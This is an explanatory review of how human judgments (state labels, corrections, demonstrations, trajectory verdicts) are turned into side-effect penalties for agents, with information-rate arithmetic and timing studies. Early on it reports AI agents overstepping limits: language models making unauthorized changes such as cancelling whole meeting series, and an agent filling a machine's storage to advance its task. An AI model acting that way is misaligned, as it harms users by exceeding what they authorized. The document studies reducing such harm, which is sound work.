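# Label detail and annotator effort in learning side-effect penalties

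## Side effects, penalty functions and the judgments people can give

A side effect is an undesired change that an agent causes while doing its task and that its reward does not account for. The agent can be any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot, a self-driving car or a language model with access to somebody's email. One remedy is to collect people's judgments of what the agent did or might do and turn them into a penalty that the agent takes into account when it plans.

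The damage from side effects is often mundane. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models, including the now older GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the model made a change the user had not authorized, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the request concerned only one. Among runs that met the user's goal, the share was 12.8%. That figure is high largely because of ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked first and the goal automatically counted as met. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the share among runs that met the goal was 4.1%. In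 *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, one agent used up all the machine's storage to make progress on its task, risking a crash.

The office benchmark could count violations because its makers listed, for each task, the changes the user had authorized. A deployed agent usually has no such list.

### How an incomplete reward does damage

Researchers usually describe such an agent with a Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment. An action is something the agent can do in that state, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The reward is a number for taking a given action in a given state. A policy picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy maximizes expected total reward, often with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state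 depends only on the current state and action.

An optimal policy is optimal only for the reward it is given. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) notes that rewarding an agent for making a widget may be easy, but penalizing the many things that could go wrong along the way is hard. Designers cannot foresee every side effect, they deploy agents in settings that differ from the ones they tested in, and people disagree about which side effects are acceptable. In South Korea, for example, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. Testing in homes where people sleep in beds would be unlikely to reveal this problem.

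Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, studied the problem with a robot that pushes a box to a goal across a 15 by 15 grid. The robot's reward depends only on time, and every action takes one unit. The state records the robot's position, whether it is pushing the box, and the surface under it. Pushing the box over one kind of surface, such as a delicate rug, is a severe side effect with a penalty of 10. The penalty is 5 on a second kind, such as a hard-wearing rug, and 0 elsewhere. The robot starts without these penalty values.

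Suppose the shortest route takes ten pushes, three of them over the delicate rug, and a detour around the rug takes fourteen. If the reward counts only time, a robot with no malfunction will take the shorter route and do 30 points of damage that the reward leaves out.

The robot lacks a penalty function, a learned function that assigns a cost to each action in each state according to the side effect it causes. The 2022 work covers only side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, that always follow from the same action in the same state, and that leave the task achievable. An owner may accept some of these, such as a little dirt on the rug if avoiding the rug would make the job take ten times as long.

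Some methods discourage side effects without asking anyone for judgments, for instance by penalizing every departure from a baseline state of the world. Such a penalty applies to welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones, because it contains no information about what people want.

### From judgments to a new plan

The procedure below comes from *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), and later work on learned penalties mostly changes parts of it.

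1. Collect judgments. People assess some of the robot's actions, or the robot's designers let it explore in a simulator that returns penalties.
2. Train a predictor. Nobody can judge every situation, so a statistical model has to fill in the rest. Saisubramanian and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and gave it only two facts about the state: whether the robot is pushing the box, and on what surface. The grid has 225 squares, but these two facts combine in only six ways, so a judgment about one square of delicate rug informs the prediction for all of them.
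3. Add the predicted penalty to the planning problem.
4. Replan. The robot computes a new policy that takes account of both the task and the penalty.

The original task reward stays unchanged throughout. Its designers have already tested it, and rewriting it could introduce new faults and take the system out of service while they test it again.

The third step comes in two forms. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, use a weighted sum of the task reward $R_T$ and the learned penalty $\hat{R}_N$:

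$$R = w_1 R_T + w_2 \hat{R}_N$$

The planner computes this total for each action in each state, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much each term counts. In their experiments, both terms are costs and both weights are 1. Saisubramanian and colleagues instead rank the objectives. Their planner optimizes task performance first, then minimizes the penalty among policies whose expected task performance is within a fixed allowance, called the slack, of the best.

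In the example, equal weights give the rug route a total cost of 10 + 30 = 40 and the detour 14, so the robot takes the detour. If the penalty's weight is cut to a tenth, the totals become 13 and 14, and the robot crosses the rug. In the ranked version with slack, the detour becomes permissible once the owner tolerates four extra units of time, whatever the size of the penalty. The weighted sum therefore requires a rate for trading time against dirty rugs, while the ranked version requires only a limit on delay.

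That limit can be tighter than it sounds, because the ranked planner allows each state only a small share of the slack, equal to the slack multiplied by one minus the discount factor. With the discount factor of 0.95 in the 2022 experiments, a slack of 4 comes to 0.2 per state. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023) built two tiny floors on which the robot could prevent all damage by wrapping the box, at a cost of 5, and set the slack to exactly 5. The ranked planner never avoided the damage, even with a perfect model of the harm. Comparing kinds of label by the damage that remains at the end can therefore be misleading, since the planner can make a robot behave badly even when its labels are excellent.

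### What a person can be asked

Judgments differ in label granularity, which is how much behaviour each one covers. The finest is the state label, a judgment of one action in one state. The coarsest is the trajectory label, a single judgment of a trajectory, which is the full sequence of states and actions in one run of the agent. A person can also judge a segment, a contiguous part of a trajectory, as one unit. A feature label concerns a property of the world, such as whether the robot may dirty a rug, and applies wherever that property occurs.

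| Kind of judgment | What the person assesses | Example with the box-pushing robot | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty | One action in one state | Pushing the box onto this square of delicate rug costs 10 | Nothing about this action, if the number is right |
| Approval of an action | One action in one state | Pushing the box onto this square is not acceptable | How bad it is |
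| Correction | A run in progress, at the step where the person steps in | The person stops the robot at the edge of the rug and has it push left | Whether other directions were also fine |
| Feature permission | A property of the world | The robot may dirty the hard-wearing rug but not the delicate one | How much a violation matters |
| Segment verdict | A stretch of consecutive steps | The six pushes between the door and the table are not acceptable | Which of the six did the harm |
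| Trajectory verdict | A whole run | This run, from start to goal, caused severe damage | Which part of the run was to blame |
| Comparison | Two alternatives, here two runs | The run around the rug is better than the run across it | Whether either run is acceptable |

The order from fine to coarse is only approximate. A feature permission has no length in time, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the size of the judged item and its abstraction (raw behaviour or features of it) as separate dimensions. Comparisons also vary in size. Anand and Saisubramanian have people choose the safer of two actions in a single state, which is as fine-grained as an approval.

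*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes temporal granularity, roughly the stretch of behaviour that an answer is about, from value granularity, which runs from choices among a few options to answers on a continuous scale. A plain approval judgment and one with a severity attached ("not acceptable, mild") cover the same single action, but only the second can distinguish the hard-wearing rug from the delicate one. Without the severity, Saisubramanian and colleagues assign every rejected action the largest penalty in the problem, so both rugs get the same penalty. This does no harm if the robot can avoid both, but if it has to cross one, it has no reason to choose the hard-wearing rug.

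A learner makes some assumptions when it interprets a person's answer. After a correction, the learner in the 2022 work treats every action except the one the person gave as unacceptable in that state. If the robot could have gone safely either left or right around the rug and the person happened to say left, the learner wrongly penalizes going right. It makes a similar assumption with demonstrations, in which the person performs the whole task and the learner penalizes the robot's own choice wherever it differs from the person's.

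A detailed label can be hard to give even when it is short. The 2022 paper describes exact penalties as an ideal that people can rarely provide. It adds that even a yes-or-no label is difficult when an action is shown in isolation, because the person cannot see what the robot is doing overall. Corrections avoid this difficulty, but the person has to watch the robot constantly.

Human input is limited by a feedback budget, which papers measure in different units. Saisubramanian and colleagues count queries or feedback signals. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) counts the states whose reward a learner can observe. Anand and Saisubramanian subtract a term for each feedback format, meant to represent time or mental effort. A method that needs fewer queries may therefore take more hours if each query is slow to answer.

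### Harm that builds up over a run

Many harms become visible only over several steps, unlike the earlier example, where the rug is dirty as soon as the box goes onto it. Srivastava and colleagues also use a version of the box-pushing task in which the damage is mild if the robot has dirtied between 1 and 25% of the rug by the end of its run, and severe above that. In their driving example, a passenger may not mind one fast drive through a puddle but may object if the car does it all the way home. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (Low, Kumar and Sanner, 2023) uses a dirty zone that an agent may cross harmlessly in a single time step; two or three steps in it are a mild side effect, and four or more are a severe one.

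A penalty for each step cannot express this. Suppose a rug has twenty squares that look alike to the robot, and the penalty is 5 for mild damage and 10 for severe damage, as before. The total penalty should then be 5 for one to five dirty squares and 10 for six or more. If the penalty function assigns $p$ to each square, a run that dirties $n$ of them gets a total of $np$. Getting one square right requires $p = 5$, but then the total is 25 instead of 5 for five squares and 30 instead of 10 for six, so no value of $p$ fits all three cases. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs penalties that add up step by step.

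State labels are also hard to give. Whether one more push onto the rug is acceptable depends on how much of the rug is already dirty, and the question does not include that information. An annotator who approves the push early in one run and rejects it late in another is being consistent, but the predictor receives contradictory labels for situations it represents as identical.

In principle the designer could add the history to the state. For the twenty-square rug, recording which squares are already dirty would multiply the number of states the robot has to plan over by more than a million (2^20). The designer would also have to know beforehand which part of the history is relevant, and a side effect is by definition something the designer missed. The distinction between the two kinds of harm therefore depends partly on what the robot's state includes. If it leaves out the surface under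 the box, even the simple version of the rug problem produces conflicting labels.

Srivastava and colleagues ran the ranked, step-by-step planner on the cumulative rug. With a slack of 20 or 25%, it caused severe damage in about 95% of simulated runs, even though it had a perfect model of one-step harm. But the same planner did damage in about 97% of runs on the one-step version, where history doesn't matter and the damage probably comes from spreading the slack thinly. The case against relying on state labels here therefore rests more on the arithmetic than on this experiment.

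A verdict on the whole trajectory can capture cumulative harm because the person sees how the run ended. Low and colleagues add that a category such as "mild" or "severe" is easier to elicit than a number. However, a rejected run does not show which steps caused the rejection, a problem known as credit assignment. Coarse labels therefore shift part of the work from the annotator to the learner, which may need many more labels to do it.

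People's patience varies from moment to moment as well. In the journal version of *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, Anand et al. (2026) describe someone supervising a household robot who will correct it in detail near a fragile vase but wants to give only quick approvals during routine motion. Suppose the owner of the box-pushing robot is willing to spend two hours teaching it. Should the owner spend them approving single pushes, watching runs and correcting them, answering a few questions about which rugs matter, judging finished runs, or doing some mixture of these?

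## Working out what a label tells and what it costs

To divide those two hours well, the owner needs to know how much information each kind of answer provides and how long it takes to give. Information theory offers a way to calculate the first, but the second has to come from timing people.

### Entropy and the information rate

An answer is worth little if the owner could have predicted it. If 99 pushes in 100 are harmless, "acceptable" is no surprise, and only the rare "not acceptable" teaches the robot much. Entropy is the average surprise over the possible answers. For a yes/no label that comes out "harmful" with probability $q$, it is

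$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

and its unit is the bit. The surprise of an answer with probability $q$ is $\log_2(1/q)$, and each term weights one answer's surprise by how often that answer occurs. A label that could equally well go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two possible answers allow. If $q$ is 1%, "harmful" carries 6.6 bits and "harmless" only 0.014, and the average is 0.081.

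Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty from an answer. If people never make mistakes, a yes/no label reduces uncertainty about the thing they judged by exactly its entropy. The information rate divides the gain by the human time. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, write it as

$$R = \frac{I(\theta; o)}{\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]}$$

where $\theta$ is what the learner wants to find out, $o$ is the person's answer and $I$ is the information gain. The cost can be anything that people run short of, such as mental effort. In their experiments it is seconds.

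### A run of fifty steps

Suppose a run has 50 steps and each step is harmful with probability $p$, independently of the others. The annotator rejects the run if any step is harmful, so the chance of rejection is $1-(1-p)^{50}$. Suppose also that a state label takes 2 seconds and a trajectory label takes 25. These times are invented for illustration.

| Chance that a step is harmful | Chance that the run is rejected | Bits per state label | Bits per trajectory label | State label, bits per second | Trajectory label, bits per second |
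|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.011 | 0.281 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 39.5% | 0.081 | 0.968 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 0.469 | 0.047 | 0.234 | 0.002 |

At 1%, step labels and run verdicts yield almost the same amount of information for the same annotator time. In 100 seconds, the annotator can either label all fifty steps of one run, which yields 4.0 bits, or give verdicts on four runs, which yields 3.9 bits.

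When 10% of steps are harmful, nearly every run contains some harm, so a rejection provides almost no information. It raises the probability that any particular step was harmful from 10% to only 10.05%. State labels have more than a hundred times the information rate in this case.

When each step has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the trajectory label provides about twice as much information per second of annotator time as the step label. Approving a single harmless step adds very little information, whereas accepting a run clears fifty steps in 25 seconds. Rejections are rare, and a rejection raises the probability that any given step is harmful only from 0.1% to 2%, so someone still has to find the harmful step, for instance by repeatedly halving the run.

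The two labeling times affect which label has the higher rate only through their ratio. When the frequency of harm is 1%, the trajectory label has the higher rate if it takes less than about 12 times as long as a state label. At 0.1% it can take 25 times as long, and at 10% it would have to take a tenth of the time. So the frequency of harm matters more than the exact times, and it changes as the robot learns. On this model, a robot that does damage constantly should get state labels, and trajectory labels become worthwhile once damage is rare.

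The same arithmetic applies when medical laboratories mix several people's samples and test the mixture. According to *Application-oriented mathematical algorithms for group testing* (2020), a pooled test yields a full bit only if it has a 50% chance of coming out positive. For a run of fifty steps, that happens when $p$ is about 1.4%. When a large share of the samples are positive, individual tests are better, according to *Near-Optimal Pool Testing under Urgency Constraints* (2021). The 2020 paper also describes its assumption of independent infections as "not really true in practice", and harmful steps are not really independent either.

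### What the calculation leaves out

Harmful actions tend to share features. Pushes onto the delicate rug are all harmful for the same reason, so once the owner has rejected one, rejecting another on the next square adds no information, although the table counts both rejections at full value.

Clustering also changes how often the annotator rejects a run. Suppose that 10% of steps are harmful, as in the bottom row, and all of them occur in the 20% of runs that cross the rug. The annotator then rejects 20% of runs instead of 99.5%, and a verdict carries 0.72 bits instead of 0.047. The rate for state labels is still higher, but by a factor of 8 instead of more than 100.

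An interface can let a person compare groups of similar states instead of individual pairs. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) plotted states on a map with similar ones close together. The person draws loops around groups of states and ranks the groups from worst to best. The learner then treats every pair of states from different groups as a comparison, so ranking five groups of twenty produces 4,000 comparisons.

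Most of those comparisons are redundant, and the saving in time was much smaller than 4,000-fold. On a simulated two-jointed arm, cluster ranking took 1,330 seconds of human time to match the best result from comparing states one pair at a time, which took 3,345 seconds. On a simulated cheetah that had to stand on its head, the times were 1,800 and 12,489 seconds. Simulated annotators gave the answers in these tests. Zhang and colleagues measured how long real people took to rank groups but assumed 3 seconds for each single comparison. They also favored the single comparisons by making them error-free. A real person also did the cluster ranking in two of the three environments, with results similar to or better than the simulated annotator's.

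A second omission is that bits about labels are not bits about the penalty function. The table measures what an annotator reveals about fifty particular steps, while the robot needs a cost for every action in every state. The information gain about the penalty function $\theta$ is

$$I(\theta; o) = H(o) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(o \mid \theta)\right]$$

which is the entropy of the answer minus the entropy that would remain if the learner already knew $\theta$. What remains is noise, and no number of labels turns noise into knowledge. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, whose learner classifies words as positive or negative, give the example of the word "table". People might well split evenly on it, so its label has high entropy, but the split mostly reflects the fact that "table" is neutral. A learner that picked questions by entropy alone would keep asking about tables.

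*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers the extreme case of an annotator who pays no attention and clicks at random. The resulting labels have maximum entropy and carry no information. In Xing's model, a person who compares two options picks the second with probability $\sigma(\eta + \beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, $\Delta$ is how much better the second option really is, $\beta$ measures attention, and $\eta$ stands for habits such as favouring whichever option comes first. When $\beta$ is small, the information in a label is proportional to $\beta^2$, so halving the attention leaves a quarter of the information. An even split may therefore mean that the options are equally good or that their difference is hard to see. The second possibility is a worry for side effects, because a scratch on the floor is easy to miss in a video of a robot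 that has just delivered its box.

Finally, annotators make mistakes, and these matter most when harm is rare. Suppose the annotator gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, regardless of what the robot did. Of 1,000 steps with a 1% chance of harm, about 10 are harmful. The annotator rejects nine or ten of those and about 50 harmless ones, so five in six rejections are wrong. The information in a state label falls from 0.081 bits to 0.037. With the same error rate, the information in a trajectory label falls only from 0.97 bits to 0.69, because rejected runs are not rare even without errors. At a 1% chance of harm, the two labels tie without errors, but the trajectory label leads by about 50% with them.

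The error rates probably differ, though. A bad step is easier to overlook among fifty than in isolation. The lead disappears once the annotator gets about 12% of the runs wrong. But a single step can be hard to judge without its context.

Human inconsistency is easy to find. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) compared stretches of play that looked nearly identical in three simple games and found that the same evaluator had often scored them very differently at different moments. The paper's examples come from a study with 50 evaluators. Some of the differences could be legitimate reactions to earlier events in the game.

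### How long people take

None of the studies that timed people involved learning a side-effect penalty. The closest study is *TraCeS* (2025), in which an annotator watched 150-step runs of a simulated running robot and marked whether it fell. The budget was 100 labelled trajectories for each repetition of the experiment. The labels could therefore provide at most 100 bits of information per repetition, but the budget does not show how long the labelling took.

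The timed tasks varied. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues recruited people online to judge how positive words are. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) had 42 people compare videos of a robot arm moving cans into bins. *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had five annotators label recordings of a two-armed robot folding towels. For *AutoLibra* (2025), five of its authors wrote feedback on complete runs of software agents, such as web-browsing agents.

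| Source | What the person did | Time per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Xing | Chose between two tilted bars | 1.4 s when they differed most, 2.2 s when they tied |
| Martín-Urcelay and colleagues | Picked the most positive of $n$ words and labelled it | $4.01 + 0.63n$ s |
| Martín-Urcelay and colleagues | Ranked $n$ words and marked where the positive ones end | $-0.32 + 4.41n$ s |
| Lyu and colleagues | Chose the better of two robot videos | 12 s, or 16 s with visual aids |
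| Mao and colleagues | Labelled progress, regress or standstill | 115 s per sample (250 per 8-hour shift) |
| Mao and colleagues | Marked the boundaries between subtasks | 288 s per sample (100 per 8-hour shift) |
| *AutoLibra* | Wrote feedback on a whole run | Under 300 s |

In the word study, the comparison between formats depends on whether effort is counted in queries or in time. To reach 75% accuracy, the learner needed 1,310 plain labels, 468 selections from four words, or 191 rankings of four words, so ranking took 85% fewer queries than labeling. Multiplying the counts by the response times gives about 95 minutes for labels, 51 for selections and 55 for rankings, so the advantage of ranking over selection disappears. Selecting from ten words reduced the error faster per query than selecting from three, but more slowly per second. Ranking ten words, at about 44 seconds per ranking,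 had the highest information rate, and choosing queries by information rate cut learning time by more than 57% compared with plain labels.

These savings are based on response times from real participants (83 for selection and 63 for ranking, after quality checks), but the learner trained on answers from simulated annotators. The plain label's 4.37 seconds is also a modelled figure, since the participants answered only selection and ranking questions. The length of the list explains just 11% of the variation in individual selection times, so an owner planning with the information rate should expect the average over many queries to be much more reliable than the forecast for any single query.

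Labels that take longer can be worth the extra time if they are more consistent. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, one group saw two videos side by side. The other group also saw key moments, such as collisions, and a display of how unusual each run was, and took 39% longer. Each person judged ten pairs twice without being told that they were repeats, and gave the same answer 79% of the time with the plain interface and 89% with the aids.

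A rough conversion puts these results in the same units as the worked example. If each answer is independently wrong with the same probability, the error rates are about 12% and 6%. If the two videos in a pair are equally likely to be better, those error rates give 0.47 and 0.68 bits per label, or 0.040 and 0.042 bits per second. The aids therefore don't lower the information rate, and they leave the learner with fewer wrong labels. However, consistency is an imperfect measure of accuracy. Someone who always prefers the faster arm is perfectly consistent but may never notice that it nearly knocks over a can. People's confidence is no better a guide, since the two groups' confidence ratings did not differ significantly.

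In the bar-tilt data, people took longest over the choices that were closest to a tie. A learner that selects questions with uncertain answers tends to ask these, so assuming a fixed time per query will underestimate how long they take. The response times are also informative. A choice carried 0.33 bits about the direction and size of the difference together, but almost none (0.0001 bits) about its size alone, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. That is little, but an annotation tool can record it without asking the person anything more.

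In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of collecting labels from 44 people who sorted crates next to a robot in virtual reality. Participants judged whether the robot kept enough distance. Some answered whenever a prompt appeared, and others opened the question themselves whenever they wanted. Prompts produced 9.2 answers per person against 5.2, with no credible difference in mental workload or in the time per answer. But 93% of the prompted answers were positive, compared with 78% of the volunteered ones.

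If the answers are treated as independent, the prompted ones had a total entropy of about 3.4 bits per person and the volunteered ones 4.0, so the volunteered answers carried more information despite being fewer. They also tracked much more closely how safe people later said they had felt. The prompts appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, when people may have been inclined to approve, and better timing might remove this disadvantage. The analysis excluded four people who gave no feedback, and a robot that relies on volunteered feedback would learn nothing from people like them.

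Longer clips can also make each verdict less informative, in addition to any extra viewing time. In the human study of *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated clips of up to 200 steps because 50 steps were too short to judge the behaviour adequately. In the worked example with a 1% chance of harm per step, going from 50 to 200 steps would raise the rejection rate to 87% and cut the information in a verdict from 0.97 bits to 0.57.

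### When a model does the labelling

In the towel-folding study, an annotator labelled 100 samples a shift when marking the exact start and end of each of eight subtasks, and 250 when judging only whether the robot was getting closer to its goal, moving away from it or standing still. The simpler labels do not seem to have hurt the robot's performance. With the same method of weighting the training data, its success rate was 78.5% with subtask boundaries and 92.3% with three-way labels, although the model that learned from the labels also changed.

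Mao and colleagues then trained a model on an initial set of human labels and used it to label the rest. It processed more than 400,000 samples in eight hours on one graphics processor. Qwen3-VL, a general model for images and text that they used to find subtask boundaries, processed about 3,000 in the same time. The speedup is 133-fold over Qwen3-VL and would be 1,600-fold over a human annotator, although the paper gives 133 as the speedup over humans.

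Even that ratio may compare labels for short intervals with labels for whole episodes. The model makes 14.1 predictions a second, or about 406,000 in eight hours, and each covers one short interval. A person who spends nearly two minutes on a sample is probably labelling a whole episode, since the episodes last 74 seconds on average. Whatever the right ratio is, one more label takes almost no human effort once the model exists.

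Using a model to produce labels lowers the price of each label more than it adds to the supply of human judgment. The model extrapolates from the labels it was trained on, so 400,000 of its answers contain less new information about what people want than 400,000 human labels would. A general model can add information from elsewhere, such as that people usually object to mud on rugs, but that doesn't reveal that a particular owner is about to throw the rug away.

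Labels that take little effort are still useful for deciding what a person should check. Suppose each of 1,000 steps has a 1% chance of harm, and a model misclassifies 5% of harmful steps and 5% of harmless ones. It flags about 59 steps. At 2 seconds per step, the owner can check those in 118 seconds, instead of 2,000 seconds for all 1,000, and on average finds 9.5 of the 10 harmful steps.

The remaining half a step is hard to find. A model's mistakes are rarely random. If its training labels never included the hard-wearing rug, it may miss every push onto that rug, and the owner will never see one among the flagged steps. Randomly checking the unflagged steps is a slow way to find these misses. Even if the mistakes were random, 100 checks would take 200 seconds and find a missed harm only about one time in twenty. A small test set can't rule out such misses either. Mao and colleagues' model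 recognized all twelve failed runs in its test, but a model that misses a fifth of failures would pass the same test about 7% of the time.

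## Labelling single states and actions

The owner of the box-pushing robot might start with state labels, the most detailed kind. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared five ways of collecting them. Each produces the same kind of record (a state, an action and a penalty), so the same predictor and planner can be used with all five. The methods differ in what the person has to do and in how often the recorded penalty is wrong.

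### Five formats

In the ideal format, the robot picks state-action pairs at random, without repeats, and the person gives the exact penalty for each. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* treats this as an upper bound on learning, because the penalties are correct and random selection isn't biased towards any part of the house.

With approval feedback, a judge sees the same random pairs but answers only yes or no. The learner records 0 for an approved action and the largest penalty, 10, for a rejected one. A strict judge rejects every harmful action, while a lenient judge rejects only severely harmful ones.

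With corrections, the robot carries out its original plan while a person watches. When the person sees an unacceptable action, they stop the robot and name an acceptable one, or the least harmful one if every action does damage. The learner records 0 for the named action and for every action the person allowed. It records 10 for all other actions in the state where the person stopped the robot.

With demonstrations, the learner compares each step the person takes with what the robot would have done there. It records 0 where the two agree and 10 for the robot's action where they differ. The robot uses the demonstration only to find suspicious parts of its own plan, not to imitate the person.

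| Format | Push onto delicate rug (true penalty 10) | Push onto hard-wearing rug (true penalty 5) | Push onto plain floor (true penalty 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Strict approval | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Lenient approval | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Correction | 10 | 10 | 0, or 10 for a harmless move the person didn't name |
| Demonstration | 10 where the person moved differently, no label off the person's path | The same | 0 where the person made the same move, 10 where the person moved differently |

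The errors in the two approval rows matter most when the robot has to choose between harms. Suppose one route to the goal crosses three squares of delicate rug, with a true penalty of 30, and the only other route crosses four squares of hard-wearing rug, with a true penalty of 20. Strict approval leads the learner to predict 30 and 40, so the robot ruins the delicate rug. Lenient approval leads it to predict 30 and 0, so the robot correctly crosses the hard-wearing rug. But if there is also a detour that avoids both rugs, a robot trained on lenient labels will still cross the hard-wearing rug to save a single step.

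### What one correction implies

Suppose the robot is at the edge of the delicate rug and about to push the box up onto it. Pushing left, right or down would keep the box on plain floor. The owner stops the robot and has it push left.

| Move | True penalty | Recorded penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 10 |
| Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 10 |
| Down | 0 | 10 |

Two of the four labels from one intervention are wrong. In general, if a state has $n$ moves and $h$ of them are harmful, the rule wrongly penalizes the $n - h - 1$ harmless moves that the person didn't name. For a robot arm that can move in dozens of directions, most of the labels from an intervention could be wrong.

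How much this matters depends on the other labels. If the robot has pushed right on plain floor nine other times without interruption, and the predictor averages the ten labels, each such push gets a penalty of 1, which under equal weights is as bad as one extra step. With only one other uninterrupted push, the penalty would be 5.

The error comes from the labelling rule, and other rules avoid it. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) had already used corrections to label only the agent's own action, as unacceptable if the overseer steps in and acceptable otherwise. In the example, this gives one correct label and no wrong ones. RLIF, described in *UniIntervene++* (2026), gives a negative reward when an intervention starts and does not assume that the person's replacement was close to the best action.

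The broad rule is useful when most of the alternatives are harmful too. In the second task of the 2022 experiments, a car splashes water if it drives through a puddle fast. If the car can go in four directions at two speeds, it has eight moves in a puddle, and the four fast ones are harmful. When a passenger replaces a fast move with a slow one, the broad rule records seven penalties, four of them correct. The narrow rule penalizes only one of the four harmful moves.

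Both rules assume that people step in when they see a bad action and otherwise don't. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, tested this with eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, for 24 runs and about 200,000 steps in total. Compared with the best available action, the robot's choices were about equally good whether or not people took over at that moment. People took over when the robot had stopped making progress over a stretch of steps. Their own actions were often worse than those of a well-trained robot, though some of the differences seem to reflect another way of doing the task, such as grasping an object from the other side.

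These people were teaching a robot to complete tasks, and they might react differently to visible damage. The result is still worrying for side effects. A robot that takes the short route across the rug is making good progress, so a supervisor who watches mainly for stalling would not intervene, and the learner would record a penalty of 0 for every push. If the supervisor then takes over because the robot is stuck in a corner, the learner penalizes moves that did no harm.

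A learner can also be more cautious about what it infers when nobody intervenes. *MILE* (2025) uses a model of when people intervene to turn both interventions and their absence into probabilities over actions, instead of assuming that every uninterrupted action is correct. In simulation, it reached near-optimal success on several tasks with only a handful of runs that included interventions. For side effects, such a model would have to describe how people react to damage, which may differ from how they react to a stalled robot.

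### Why demonstrations raise false alarms

Suppose the goal is three squares to the right and three squares up, with no rug in between, so all twenty shortest routes are harmless. The robot plans to go right whenever it can and then up, but the owner happens to go up first and then right. In each of the first three states, the owner moves up where the robot would have moved right, so the learner wrongly records a penalty of 10. From the top row on, both go right, and the learner records no more penalties.

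Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this "action mismatch noise". It gets worse as the judge becomes more lenient, because more of the differences between actions are harmless. Demonstrations can also miss real harm. If an owner stays well away from the rug, the demonstration provides no labels for the squares beside it, which the robot's own route may cross.

Asking the person about each mismatch is an obvious remedy for the false alarms, but it sometimes made matters worse when Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried it with simulated overseers. One of their tests used a version of the game FlappyBird in which the bird has to fly low near copper pipes but the agent can't tell copper from steel. They trained a classifier to flag states in which the agent should ask for help. The results with a lenient judge were as follows.

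| Feedback used to train the classifier | Reward | Share of steps on which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None, agent never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations with mismatches reviewed | −373 | 5% |
| Demonstrations without review | −186 | 23% |
| Corrections | −125 | 14% |
| None, agent always asks | 13 | 100% |

Without the review, false alarms made the agent ask for help early, before it reached the dangerous region. The review marked those early states as safe, and the demonstrations had not shown the dangerous states, so the agent flew high into them without asking for help. Corrections avoided this problem because they came from states the agent itself had reached. When the judge was strict and accepted only the best action, the review did not cause this problem, and reviewed demonstrations scored −151, compared with −147 for corrections.

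An owner who reviews mismatches should therefore also collect some labels along the robot's own route. Otherwise the review may remove a safety margin that the robot had only by accident.

### What the simulations found

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the five formats on box pushing and on driving, with five maps for each task and 100 trials of planning and execution. Simulated people supplied all the labels. In the driving task, each fast move has a cost of 1 and each slow move has a cost of 2. A fast move through a puddle carries a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby.

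When the agent could avoid all harm, exact penalties and strict approval greatly reduced the damage once it had 500 labels. Corrections needed fewer labels. Lenient approval did worse because it gave no information about mild harm. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but they did not always minimize the damage, even with larger budgets. Some showed safe actions that took more time than the planner's slack allowed, so the agent couldn't use them.

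The researchers then removed every clean path from the box-pushing maps and allowed the robot a slack of 15% of the task's expected cost. Strict approval did worse than before, as the two-rug example would suggest, while demonstrations now matched the other formats. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* reports similar results for driving. But Saisubramanian and colleagues later wrote that the driving task has no unavoidable side effects, since the car can always slow down, so it is safest to rely on the box-pushing results alone.

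In a later simulated comparison, Anand and Saisubramanian again found that corrections reduced damage with the least feedback. They also tested a version of approval in which the person rates how severe the harm is, and it performed about as well as plain approval. This is surprising because harm was unavoidable in two of their tasks, where knowing the severity should help most. The learner may have received too little feedback to distinguish mild from severe harm. They have not yet tested these methods with real users, and their simulated people always answer immediately and accurately.

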